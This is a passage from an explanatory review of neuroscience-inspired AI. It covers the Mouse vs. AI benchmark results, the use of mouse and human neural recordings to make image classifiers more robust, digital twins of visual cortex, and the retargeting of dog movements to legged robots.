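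The score is low partly for reasons that have little to do with how brain-like a network is. The formula doesn't adjust for a noise ceiling. The mouse saw three screens covering 200 degrees, but the organisers paired the neurons only with the centre screen, which covers about 60. They recorded from the right side of the brain, which mainly responds to the left side of the view, and much of that was on another screen. The mouse could also move its eyes, which shifts the picture on the retina but not the one on the screen. Schneider and colleagues stress that running changes activity in the visual cortex, but the network's visual layers receive only images.

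### The small network that won on robustness

A team from the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City won both tracks. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) report that they began with deep networks, assuming a complicated visual task needed them, and ended up with a network of two convolutional layers.

They added gating and normalisation to the network. Gating multiplies each feature by a learned number between 0 and 1, which lets the network suppress unreliable features. Normalisation subtracts a running average from the input image and divides by a running measure of its spread. The table shows results for six of their networks. I left out a seventh, which had parallel filters of different sizes, because it never learned the task.

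| Network | Average success | Lowest success | Score | Average of the other four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, gating, normalisation | 96.8% | 94% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| Two layers, gating | 95.6% | 88% | 91.8% | 97.5% |
| Two layers | 94.2% | 89% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Four layers | 91.4% | 84% | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| 24 layers | 80.96% | 51% | 65.98% | 88.5% |
| Four layers, augmented training images | 72.6% | 47% | 59.8% | 79.0% |

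If the figures use the competition's own definitions, the last column can be calculated from the first two. Pham and colleagues instead take the first column as success in ordinary conditions and the second as success under visual changes. They conclude that the 24-layer network memorised its training scenes and lost 30 points when the scenes changed. By the organisers' definitions, the network did fairly well in four conditions and very badly in one. It would still be a poor choice for a robot, but its failure is narrower than general overfitting.

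Normalisation was the more useful addition, but it helped only in the worst condition, where success rose from 88% to 94%. Schneider and colleagues give the number of test trials per condition as 100 in one place and 500 in another. With 100 trials, the improvement is six extra successes and could easily be chance, but with 500 it is 30 and probably isn't.

The normalisation formula that Pham and colleagues use preserves differences in overall brightness between images, although they attribute its benefit to making the network insensitive to them. If the training images have an average brightness of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2, a dim image with an average of 0.3 becomes −1 after normalisation, while an ordinary one becomes 0. Dividing each image by its own brightness would remove the difference. The running average may have helped by making training more stable.

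Augmentation, which distorts training images so that a network learns to cope with variety, had a more surprising effect. The team added rain, fog, night-time scenes, changes in brightness and contrast, and random masking. The four-layer network's score fell from 87.7% to 59.8%, and it did worse in the other conditions as well as the worst one. Pham and colleagues suspect that their distortions looked unrealistic and misled the network. They tested only one set of distortions on one network, so the result shows that careless augmentation can do harm but doesn't rule out the method.

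Simplicity itself probably did not make the winner robust either. *Uncovering behavioral strategies* (Schneider et al., 2025), an earlier conference abstract, compared mice with an agent that also had two convolutional layers. The mice and the agent moved at similar speeds, and both developed a random preference for one direction, but the mice coped significantly better with most of the visual changes. The winning network has the same depth as that agent, so something else must account for much of its success, such as its training or the added components.

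The agent's worst success rate, 94%, is far above the 70% a mouse needed to count as an expert. This doesn't mean the agent is more robust, because robustness is about how much performance drops when the scene changes, and a mouse can also fail because it has drunk enough or lost interest. An agent that falls from 99% to 94% loses the same five percentage points as a mouse that falls from 78% to 73%. Schneider and colleagues report that three expert mice kept high success rates under difficult conditions over six sessions, but their paper doesn't give the rate for each condition.

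### A different network won on neurons

For the neural track the same team used a network with 16 convolutional layers and 17.8 million parameters, against 1.4 million for the small one. They submitted versions saved at different points in training. These are some of the results:

| Network | Training steps | Neural score |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,139,998 | 0.1517 |
| Large | 199,996 | 0.1507 |
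| Large | 79,998 | 0.1495 |
| Large | 199,994 | 0.1470 |
| Large | 519,976 | 0.1470 |
| Large | 59,975 | 0.1467 |
| Small | 500,027 | 0.1451 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that simple networks are better for robust behaviour, while a network must be large to resemble the brain. If so, a team that selected agents for their likeness to a mouse's brain might not get the mouse's robustness. That would matter a great deal for the idea that brain recordings can help engineers build better agents.

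The differences are very small, though. The best large network beats the small one by 0.0066. Two large networks trained for 199,996 and 199,994 steps differ by 0.0037, more than half that gap. A large network trained for only 60,000 steps reached 97% of the best score, so most of the score can't depend on long training. Pham and colleagues don't report a score for an untrained network, which might score nearly as high.

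The gap in robustness is also modest, with most of the large networks scoring between 89% and 91% on the first track, close to the plain two-layer network's 91.6%. The results count against the idea that depth ruins robustness, since a 16-layer network with 17.8 million parameters did well while a 24-layer one with about 8 million failed.

They explain the neural result by arguing that the visual cortex processes images in a rich hierarchy, which only a large network can imitate. But *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization* (2019) compared networks with recordings from mice and found that the visual areas are arranged broadly and more in parallel, not in a long sequence. A larger network may also predict neurons better for uninteresting reasons, such as having more layers from which to pick the best. Neither network could detect motion, because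 each processes one still image at a time, and Schneider and colleagues think mouse vision specialises in motion, among other things.

### The same networks on both tracks

A more basic problem with comparing the tracks is that the team's account includes no neural score for the robustness winner itself. That small network scored 95.4% on robustness after training for 1.75 million steps in two phases. The small network in the neural table is a different one with the same basic design, trained for 500,000 steps.

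Even with complete scores for the two winners, we could tell little about whether robustness and neural similarity are correlated. Suppose five networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on robustness and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on neural prediction. Different networks win the two tracks, yet the rank correlation is 0.9. A team that tunes a separate network for each score will usually end up with two different winners, however closely the scores are related.

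The organisers should have the data to check whether more robust networks tend to predict neurons better, and whether that still holds among networks of the same size. According to Mouse vs. AI's *Robust Visual Foraging Challenge @ NeurIPS 2025*, they evaluated every submission on both tracks. Repeated training runs of each network would show how much of the variation is due to chance. The Mouse vs. AI workshop programme lists talks by three other teams, from Paris, Kharagpur and Montreal, and one by the organisers on the winners and an analysis of the models. Mouse vs. AI's *Submission Guide* also mentions a summary paper to follow the competition, which would be a good place to publish the two sets of scores together.

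Studies that compared many networks have found a link between performance and resemblance to the brain. Among Aldarondo and colleagues' simulated rats, the networks that imitated better also resembled the brain more. Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained mice and agents on the same task and searched through thousands of networks. They found that the representations of the agent optimised for the task resembled activity in the mice's parietal cortex, an area that combines sensory information with plans for movement. Neither study tested robustness to unfamiliar scenes, so neither directly contradicts Pham and colleagues. But the two studies make a general split between good behaviour and brain-like activity less likely, and the competition's evidence for such a split is too weak to outweigh their findings.

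### A ball, three numbers and five seconds

Clamping the head lets a microscope film thousands of neurons during a task, but it also changes the task. A mouse on the ball feels no turning or acceleration in its inner ear when the scene turns, and it can't raise or tilt its head to see better. EPFL's *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions* (2026) describes an arena in which a camera tracked each freely moving mouse at 100 frames a second and a screen redrew a three-dimensional scene from the animal's position. When virtual walls partly hid the objects, the mice moved to places with a more informative view and adjusted their movements to how much they could see. A mouse on the ball can still shift its viewpoint by running, but it has only five seconds to do so.

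A mouse has to average at least 15 centimetres a second to cover 0.77 metres within the time limit. If it goes slower than that in fog to look more carefully, it runs out of time, and the trial counts the same as if it had never seen the target.

The agent is a gliding camera controlled by three output numbers. It has no legs, weight or balance, whereas the simulated rat has 38 motors and falls over if it uses them badly. The benchmark therefore can't test whether animal data help an agent control a body. The mouse, by contrast, has to run on a ball, and its brain activity reflects that effort. Schneider and colleagues set the conversion from ball movement to scene movement by trying values until the mice performed well. That is reasonable, since mice didn't evolve to steer a ball, but it means that mice and agents share a scene and a goal more than a way of moving.

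The task is simpler than the word "foraging" suggests. A single target always appears in view, and nothing threatens the mouse or competes for its attention. The mouse doesn't have to remember where it has looked or decide when to give up on a place. These limits suit the recording, because a thirsty mouse repeats a short trial 150 to 300 times before it stops, which gives researchers plenty of comparable data. They also make it easier for a small network to win. Two layers may be enough to spot one grey object but not enough for the other things a mouse does with its eyes.

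Other researchers are building more demanding tasks. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) introduces ForageWorld, in which agents must find food and survive in large, randomly generated worlds that they can only partly see. Many strategies work well enough there that it is hard to tell from an agent's success rate which one it uses. The researchers therefore analyse agents' behaviour and internal activity together, much as biologists do with animals. Guimaraes, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest mazes as a benchmark because mice learn them from very few attempts, and they tested people on a virtual version of a maze from an earlier mouse study. Neither track of Mouse vs. AI measures learning speed, one of the abilities that Zador and colleagues most admired in animals.

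## Neural recordings as a training signal for artificial networks

Mouse vs. AI used recordings of mouse neurons only to score finished agents. Other researchers use such recordings to train a network until its internal activity resembles an animal's, then check whether it has become better at an ordinary task, such as recognising objects in low-quality images. If it has, brain recordings could be useful even to engineers who aren't trying to understand the brain.

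Most of this work concerns vision. Image classifiers can label clean photographs more accurately than people, yet fail when an image changes in a way that a person would hardly notice. Researchers hoped that training a classifier on recordings from an animal's neurons could give it some of the robustness of natural vision.

### A classifier with a mouse penalty

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used recordings from mice to help train an image classifier. In each experiment they showed a mouse 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each, while a microscope recorded about 8,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex that processes sight. They then trained the classifier both to name the object in a picture and to have similar internal activity for two photographs whenever the mouse's neural activity was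 similar.

To score the similarity S of two photographs, they subtracted the average activity pattern from each photograph's pattern and took the cosine of the angle between the results. A score of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. They did the same for the network's internal activity and trained it to reduce

loss = classification error + α × ( arctanh(S of network) − arctanh(S of mouse) )²

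The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, and α sets the weight given to the mouse data (20 in the main experiments). Suppose two photographs have a similarity of 0.6 in the mouse and 0.2 in the network. The arctanh values are 0.693 and 0.203, and their squared difference is 0.24, so the penalty is 20 × 0.24, or 4.8. If training raises the network's similarity to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.4. The penalty depends only on these similarities, so no unit in the network has to copy a particular neuron.

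Mouse neurons are noisy, and the mice saw most of the photographs only once. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate small network to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the mouse's pupil and its running speed, and used the predicted responses in place of the real ones. They checked this on 100 photographs that the mice saw ten times each. Similarities computed from the predicted responses had a correlation of 0.73 with those computed from responses averaged over the repeats, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single showings. The classifier learned from this model of the mouse, an early digital twin. Using the raw recordings instead gave a smaller benefit.

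The classifier sorted small pictures into ten categories. Under the heaviest random noise, it was right about half the time, compared with about 20% for the same network without the penalty, and it was only slightly less accurate on clean pictures. Li and colleagues also ran adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier name the wrong category. The table gives the median size of that change, in brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

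| Training | Smallest change that fools the classifier |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.64 |
| Penalty from another trained network's similarities | 0.71 |
| Penalty from mouse similarities, shuffled among the pairs | 0.77 |
| Penalty from mouse similarities | 0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 7.4 |

The shuffled control assigns the mouse's numbers to the wrong pairs of photographs, so it contains no information about what the mouse saw, yet it still produced more than half of the gain. The first four results are also all smaller than one brightness level, the finest difference that an ordinary image file can store. Adversarial training, in which the classifier practises on attacked pictures, was over eight times as effective. Li and colleagues reply that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and tends to protect only against the kind of attack it practised on, whereas nobody designed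 the mouse penalty to resist attacks. That is a fair defence of the idea, but the mouse data contributed little to the result.

They also said they didn't know which property of the mouse's activity helped, and called this the most important question. If they knew, they could build that property into a network without recording more mice.

### How much of the mouse a blur can replace

Four years later, an overlapping group, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), argued in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that networks trained on brain data are more robust partly because they rely more on the coarse components of images, such as broad patches of light and dark. Random noise and adversarial attacks mostly disturb the fine components, such as edges and texture.

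One test used hybrid pictures, which combine, for example, the coarse components of a ship with the fine components of a frog. It measured where a classifier's label changed from "frog" to "ship" as the line between coarse and fine moved. On a scale where 1 is the finest detail the picture can hold, the label changed at 0.53 for an ordinary classifier and at 0.37 for the mouse-trained one, which therefore needed much less of the ship's detail to label the picture a ship.

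This probably comes from the mouse's poor eyesight. Neurons in its primary visual cortex respond best to about 0.04 cycles per degree, where a cycle is one light bar and one dark bar. The photographs covered about 67.5 degrees of the mouse's view, so its neurons preferred patterns with fewer than three cycles across the picture. The same calculation gives about 16 cycles for a monkey that looked at smaller pictures.

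If the mouse's coarse vision causes the gain, monkey data should help less, and they did. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, had trained a classifier to predict the responses of monkey neurons as a side task. In the 2023 comparison, Li and colleagues found that mouse data raised the average change needed to fool a classifier from 1.34 to 3.09 brightness levels, while monkey data raised it from 1.93 to 2.64. These attacks had to produce one particular wrong answer, which takes a bigger change than producing any wrong answer. The two experiments used different networks, pictures and ways of fitting the neurons, so the comparison is rough. Still, the larger gain from mouse data doesn't fit well with the idea that the classifier inherits an animal's skill at seeing.

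The researchers then stopped using neural recordings. They put a fixed blurring layer, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, in front of an ordinary classifier and chose a blur that left accuracy on clean pictures at about 90%. The blurred classifier was roughly as robust as a group of published networks that used more elaborate methods. Most of those networks fell close to the curve traced by varying the strength of the blur, though the ones designed for corrupted pictures did not. Too much blur made performance worse. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the strength of the blur explained less.

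The experiment doesn't show whether a blur does everything the mouse data did. It left the mouse-trained network out of that comparison because that network used greyscale pictures and the others used colour. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) provides some indirect evidence. It reports a correlation of 0.83 between how similar two pictures are pixel by pixel and how similar they are in a model of mouse visual cortex, so much of the information from the mice was already in the photographs. It uses the pixel similarities in the same kind of penalty, without using animal recordings.

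A preference for coarse detail doesn't fully explain robustness either. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a classifier that learned from coarse components alone and had no resistance to a strong attack.

### Brain scans give a different answer

The most careful test of the coarse-detail explanation uses human brain scans. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that earlier work had fitted to scans from seven areas along the ventral stream, the part of the visual system that recognises objects. Classifiers fitted to areas further along the stream were more robust. Fitting them to random noise, or to the brain's responses to the wrong pictures, didn't produce the improvement. This control result is stronger than the one for mice, where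 shuffled data gave half of the gain.

The robust networks relied more on coarse detail, below 3.5 cycles per picture, and the rank correlation between this reliance and the gain in robustness was 0.87. The correlation was even higher, 0.98, for a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles that people depend on to recognise objects. One would guess from these correlations alone that the middle band makes a network robust.

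Shao and colleagues then imposed each preference directly. They scrambled everything outside the chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training pictures, which pushed the network to use what remained. Steering networks towards the middle band made them less robust, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. Steering them towards coarse detail helped modestly, even though it changed what they relied on far more than the brain data had. Networks steered towards both bands did worse than an ordinary network. In a separate experiment, they filtered the training pictures, which is closer to blurring, and found no benefit. None of these methods made the networks' internal activity much more like the brain's.

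Shao and colleagues conclude that the preference for certain detail is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations. This seems to contradict the 2023 result, but the two studies used different interventions. A blurring layer stays in front of the classifier, so it also smooths away part of any attack. Shao and colleagues altered only some of the training pictures, so the attacks reached their networks untouched. The brain data also differ, because mouse primary visual cortex is coarse and comes early in visual processing, while the most useful human areas come late. Coarse vision may therefore explain much of the mouse result and little of the human one.

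Shao and colleagues suspect that the human data also supplies information about how categories are arranged. In earlier work, networks guided by brain data placed pictures of the same category closer together and made different categories easier to separate. Copying only the rough geometry of human representations produced the same kind of benefit, though not the same amount. If Shao and colleagues are right, engineers may again be able to use the property without the full recordings.

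Gains in ordinary accuracy are less clear than gains in robustness. The mouse penalty slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) reports that an earlier method based on monkey recordings slightly improved accuracy, but that it was unclear whether such penalties could bring significant gains on complex natural images.

### Networks that act

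All of these classifiers label still pictures. A robot has to act on what it sees, and its actions change what it sees next, so a benefit for a classifier may not carry over to a robot. None of the simulated rats, flies, fish or mice discussed so far was trained on recorded neural activity.

Two earlier studies that Safarani and colleagues describe come closer. One used recordings from the monkey superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs gaze, to constrain a network that predicts eye movements, and the network generalised better. The other trained the lower layers of a network on recordings from a motion-sensitive area of monkey cortex while the network learned visual odometry, the estimation of a camera's movement from its images. A robot needs both skills, but neither network controls a body, so its mistakes do not affect its later inputs.

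Mouse vs. AI already has most of what a proper test needs. The organisers could train one group of agents with a penalty based on mouse neurons, a second with the same penalty but shuffled data, and a third with a blurring layer, then compare how often each group reaches the target in unfamiliar conditions. Existing results suggest that the benefit of neural data would be modest. Li and colleagues compared types of corruption and found that neural data helped most against fine-grained pixel noise. Fog, one of the competition's conditions, is a coarse corruption, and a network that relies on coarse detail has less protection against it.

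### More recordings and more mice

The 2019 classifier learned from eight recording sessions, and it improved most when a good predictive model cleaned up the data. Much better predictive models now exist. The best known is a foundation model, a large network that researchers train once on a lot of data and then adapt to many purposes. Andreas Tolias, who co-wrote both mouse papers by Li and colleagues, published it with his team in *Nature* in 2025. Weiler explains in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that they trained it on brain activity recorded while mice watched action movies. The recordings came from eight mice and lasted about 900 minutes.

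No neuron in one mouse corresponds exactly to a neuron in another, so the *Nature* model has a core shared by all the mice and a separate readout for each one. The core turns a video into a set of features, and each readout combines those features to predict the responses of that mouse's neurons. To add a new mouse, the researchers keep the core and fit only a new readout, which needs far less recording than training a new model from scratch. The model also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus it was not trained on, such as fields of dots that drift together.

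The team also used the model to study how neurons connect. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), neurons were more likely to connect with others that respond to the same thing, such as the colour blue, than with those that respond to the same part of the visual field. The researchers plan to extend the method to other brain areas and to primates.

The 2019 similarity penalty also avoids the matching problem, by comparing pictures instead of neurons. Li and colleagues found that the similarities varied less between mice or recording sessions than between repeated showings of the same picture. This stability is useful to engineers because a training signal should reflect what mice have in common rather than the quirks of one animal.

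Watching films is passive, whereas the International Brain Laboratory's brain-wide map, a large set of Neuropixels recordings, comes from mice making decisions. A mouse turns a wheel to report whether a stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and earns a reward if it is correct. The map contains 75,708 neurons from 279 brain areas. The average of about 270 neurons per area is pooled from several mice, so anyone modelling one area in detail has to combine data across animals. The map also covers only one task. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises the question of whether anyone can integrate brain-wide recordings across many behaviours, since most results so far concern one region in similar tasks, or several related regions during the same task.

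Electrodes add a similar problem within a single animal, because they drift and pick up different neurons from day to day. *NeuroLens* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 hours of recordings from one mouse that learned the wheel task over three months. From a few trials each day, it describes each neuron with 41 numbers covering its firing rate, the rhythm of its spikes and how closely it follows the neurons around it. A small network turns these numbers into an identity for the neuron, so the model can accept new neurons without further training.

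The model also learns to predict its own next internal state, whereas many others learn to reproduce the recorded spikes, so it can ignore details specific to one day's recording. It predicted which way the mouse would choose better than a comparable model did, and decoded the mouse's movement about as well. In a public test on later recording days, without any adjustment, it scored more than twice as high as the strongest competing model. Transfer to a different animal is harder because the brain changes as well as the sample of neurons, but a description based on how a neuron behaves could in principle work there too.

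### What a twin knows beyond its predictions

If a digital twin supplies the training signal, the classifier learns whatever the twin represents. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, using eight twins of mouse primary visual cortex. They trained all eight to predict neural activity, using the same recordings from three mice that ran freely in an arena, and varied only the part that processes the images.

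They then froze the twins and trained simple linear readouts to do three visual tasks from the twins' internal activity: identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern has, detect a faint target, and judge which way a field of dots is moving. Two of the twins compare as follows, with the neural score given as a correlation:

| Twin | Neural prediction | Faint target | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
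| Design from an earlier study | 0.527 | 0.908 | 0.776 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.906 | 0.614 |

The two twins have nearly the same neural scores and nearly the same scores for the faint target. But one identifies the orientation 78% of the time and the other 61%, where chance is 12.5%. This gap is larger than the variation between training runs. A researcher choosing by neural score would have no reason to prefer the first twin, though it would be better for training a network that has to see edges.

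Across all eight twins, those that predicted neural activity better also tended to have better readouts. The correlation was 0.88 for the faint target, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation was not statistically significant. This supports the idea that fitting neurons gives a network useful visual features. But there were only eight twins, and some designs may be better at processing images in general, which would help them both predict neurons and do the tasks. The twins did worst on motion, where the best scored 0.56 and guessing gives 0.5, although a linear readout would miss information that a twin stores in a more complicated form.

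### Does predicting a brain explain it?

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several groups are betting tens of millions of dollars that models of brain activity will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta (2026) released a model that predicts how the human brain responds to sights and sounds, and listed better AI systems among its uses. Stanford plans to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that it will be useful or feasible.

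On 11 November 2026, Bingni Brunton and Patrick Mineault published a debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. They discuss whether researchers can learn how a brain works from a model that forecasts neural responses well, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Brunton's group had previously built the digital sphinx, and Mineault had proposed embodied digital twins as a route to safer AI.

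The case for building models that predict neural activity rests largely on the experiments researchers can run on them. In a talk abstract, Tolias writes that digital twins allow "limitless in silico experiments", meaning experiments on a computer, at a scale that no living brain would permit. Researchers can show a twin a million pictures overnight and check the most surprising results in a real mouse. They can also damage or alter any part of the twin. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, in The Transmitter, describes an experiment of this kind on language models. The researchers wanted to know why models trained only on text could predict how the auditory cortex responds to speech, so they located a mechanism inside the models and disturbed it. They think a high brain-similarity score is rarely enough to show why the similarity exists.

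Sceptics answer that an accurate model can be as hard to understand as the brain it copies. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* contrasts Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of a neuron's spike with AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations used four variables to predict the spike's shape, and explained it by sodium rushing in quickly and potassium then leaving slowly. AlphaFold is very accurate, but people can't reason from it in the same way. The essay on neural foundation models raises a similar concern that models with so many parameters may never yield an explanation as compact as Newton's laws.

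The twins that Lima and colleagues tested are a concrete example of the sceptics' objection. Two models can predict neurons equally well but differ internally, so prediction alone can't show which of them, if either, works like the mouse. The objection is weaker if researchers also alter the models, because such models should respond differently to some alteration, and an experiment on a mouse could then distinguish between them.

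The mouse penalty made a classifier more robust before anyone knew why, but the explanation was still useful to engineers. Once researchers suspected that coarse vision was responsible, they could try a blurring layer, which takes a few lines of code and requires no mouse recordings.

CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* argues that recording neural activity at scale doesn't explain how behaviour arises from the loop between brain, body and surroundings. It calls for models with a controller that pursues goals and with parts that correspond to identifiable parts of an animal. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* adds that brains evolved together with their bodies, and expects artificial networks to benefit from this perspective. A model of visual cortex that is shown a fixed film has no such loop with its surroundings, because its predictions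 don't change what it sees next. Adding a body doesn't guarantee an explanation, however, since the sphinx of Brunton and colleagues walked realistically with the nervous system of a worm.

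## Animal movement transferred to legged robots

Most of the bodies discussed so far exist only in software, where a fall does no damage and the modeller decides how slippery the floor is. Legged robots have to walk on real floors, and their proportions don't match any particular animal's, so they are a good test of whether recorded animal movement is useful to engineers.

### A dog's gaits on a robot

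In *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020) made the four-legged robot Laikago trot, pace and spin by copying a dog. Laikago has three motors in each leg and a rigid trunk.

The first was retargeting, which converts movement recorded from one body into movement that a different body can perform. Peng and colleagues paired points on the dog with points on the robot, at the feet and hips. They then used inverse kinematics, a calculation that finds the joint angles that put chosen parts of a body in chosen places. For each frame, it minimised

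(squared distances between paired points) + (penalty for straying from a default pose)

Nothing in this formula represents weight or balance, so it can produce poses that the robot can't hold or move between.

The second step was motion imitation in a simulator. Half of the reward was for matching the joint angles and a fifth for placing the feet correctly. The rest was for matching the trunk's movement and the joints' speed. Each skill took about 200 million simulated steps. At 30 commands a second, a real robot would need about 77 days of non-stop movement to practise that much.

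The third step dealt with the gap between simulation and reality. A real robot responds to commands differently from a simulated one because the simulator's friction, motor strength or delays are slightly wrong. Peng and colleagues varied these settings at random during training, so the controller had to work on many slightly different robots. They also gave the controller a short code that summarised the current settings. Nobody knows the right code for the real robot, so an algorithm tried different codes on it and moved towards those that earned the most reward. This search took about 50 trials of 5 to 10 seconds for each skill.

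The table shows how well the controllers imitated five of the ten skills, where 1 is the highest possible score.

| Skill | Simulator, fixed settings | Robot, fixed settings | Robot, varied settings | Robot, varied settings and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Trot | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Backwards pace | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Spin | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
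| Steps on the spot | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The controllers copied the same retargeted clips in the first two columns, so the difference between those columns shows how large the gap is. Adaptation recovered almost all of the loss for pacing and most of it for spinning, but it didn't help with the backwards pace or with steps on the spot. The adapted controllers scored highest on seven of the ten skills.

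Laikago reached 1.08 metres a second using the dog's trot, compared with about 0.84 using the manufacturer's fastest gait. Playing the recording in reverse produced a backwards trot that reached 1.20. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers were less stable than the best hand-designed ones and couldn't perform large jumps or runs.

### A Labrador and a game of tag

Each of those controllers could only repeat its own clip. In *Lifelike Agility and Play in Quadrupedal Robots* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024), Han, Zhu and colleagues wanted a robot to use a dog's movements in situations the dog had never met. The simulated rats with reused decoders had done something similar. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, recorded a trained Labrador for about half an hour as it walked, ran, jumped and sat, and for about nine minutes on a small staircase.

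Like the rat controllers, their controller has an encoder and a decoder. It also uses a technique from image generators, replacing the encoder's output with the closest of 256 learned codes, each made of 32 numbers. After training, the codes work like a vocabulary of dog-like movements.

The team froze the decoder and trained a second network to choose a code at each moment, based on the terrain and a commanded direction and speed. Their 14-kilogram robot, MAX, climbed stairs, crept under a bar 25 centimetres high, jumped hurdles of 10 and 15 centimetres, and ran over blocks up to 25 centimetres high. The recordings contain no creeping or hurdles. A network of the same design that started without the dog's movements learned these tasks slowly or not at all. In the main robot tests, an external motion-capture system tracked the obstacles' positions for MAX, but the team later replaced it with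 a depth camera on the robot for the hurdles.

A third network learned to play tag against earlier versions of itself, rewarded only according to whether it won or lost. A researcher then steered a second MAX against it with a joystick and a conventional controller, and lost both games even though the second robot had a higher speed limit. Two games against one person are weak evidence of the network's skill. Its tactics came from self-play, since the Labrador never chased anyone in the recordings.

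### When the closest pose is a bad one

*Learning Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion with Agile Behaviors by Imitating Animals* (2023), which also uses MAX, reports that the robot is wider and lower than a Labrador. In both projects the researchers lowered the trunk and spread the legs in the retargeted clips. These adjustments are not enough when the animal does something the robot's body can't do.

In this example, a galloping dog's measurements are invented and already scaled to the robot's size. When the dog's back is straight, its hips are 40 centimetres behind its shoulders. As its hind legs swing forwards, it rounds its back, which brings its hips to 32 centimetres behind its shoulders, and its hind paws land 12 centimetres behind its shoulders. If its hips are 25 centimetres above the ground, each hind leg reaches 20 centimetres forwards and 25 down, a distance of 32 centimetres from hip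 to paw.

The robot can't bend its trunk, so its hips stay 40 centimetres back. To put its feet in the same place, each hind leg would have to reach 28 centimetres forwards and 25 down, a distance of 37.5 centimetres. If the leg is only 34 centimetres long when straight, the target is 3.5 centimetres out of reach. The pose with the smallest total error puts the feet about 2.6 centimetres short and drops the hips by about 2.3 centimetres. It also leaves the legs straight, because they have to extend fully to get as close as possible to the target. A straight leg can't push any further and barely yields on landing, so the impact jolts the trunk and may knock the robot over.

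An engineer could lower the whole trunk to about 19 centimetres, which would bring the target just within reach, but the front legs would have to bend more. If the thigh and shin are each 17 centimetres long, the knee moves from 11.5 to 14 centimetres away from the line between shoulder and foot, so the knee motor needs about 21% more torque to hold up the same weight. It then wastes almost 50% more heat, because the heat an electric motor wastes grows with the square of its torque.

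Differences between animal and robot feet also cause problems. A dog can shift its weight slightly within each paw, whereas many robots have rounded feet that touch the ground at little more than a point. When only two diagonal feet are down, the dog balances on a strip as wide as its paws, but the robot balances on a line. If the robot's centre of mass is 25 centimetres up and 1 centimetre to one side of that line, it will be 5 centimetres to the side after about 0.37 seconds unless the robot takes a step. A trotting robot usually changes feet before then, but one copying a slow movement may not.

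Changing the robot would reduce the mismatch. *Modeling of a Quadruped Robot with Spine Joints* (2022) describes a robot with joints in its back and cites experiments on such designs from as early as 1996.

Most teams repair the movement instead. For *Walk like Dogs*, Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scaled a dog's movements to the Go2, a small commercial robot, multiplying body height by 0.81 and forward speed by 0.6. Scaling alone left feet sliding and limbs sinking into the ground, so they fixed each standing foot where it had landed. They then used an optimiser to find motor commands, within the robot's limits, that followed the corrected poses in the MuJoCo simulator. Controllers learned to gallop much better from the repaired clips. On grass, the real Go2 switched from a pace to a trot by itself when an operator raised the speed from 0.6 to 1.0 metres a second with a joystick. At speeds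 where the dog data were sparse, the system that chose the movements sometimes failed to follow the command, a limit similar to the speed ceiling of the simulated rat.

Retargeting also has to adjust the timing of the recorded movement. A jump that raises the body by 40 centimetres lasts 0.57 seconds. A robot that can jump only 20 centimetres lands after 0.40 seconds, while the recorded jumper is still in the air. In *Dense Temporal Motion Retargeting for Legged Robots*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a method that chooses the playback speed at every moment together with the motor commands. They applied it to two hours of human movement and four humanoid robots. For one of these robots, adding the method to an existing retargeting system reduced the median error from 104 to 81 millimetres. The method slowed fast movements the most.

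Body mismatch is a different problem from the gap between simulation and reality. Mismatch occurs when the target movement doesn't suit the robot, so it would remain even in a perfect simulator. The gap would remain even if someone had designed the movement for that robot. Better retargeting can help only with mismatch, and varying friction during training only with the gap. Researchers can separate the two problems by running the same controller in simulation and on the robot. One of Peng and colleagues' clips, made by an animator, has the robot travel backwards while its legs walk forwards. No controller scored above 0.59 on it even in simulation, so the clip itself was a large part of the problem.

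A robot doesn't always fall when its controller can't follow a reference movement. *Kine2Go* (2026), a collection of movements for the Go2 robot, includes a jump that appeared because a controller couldn't follow a walk along an ellipse.

### Dogs, animators, video and people

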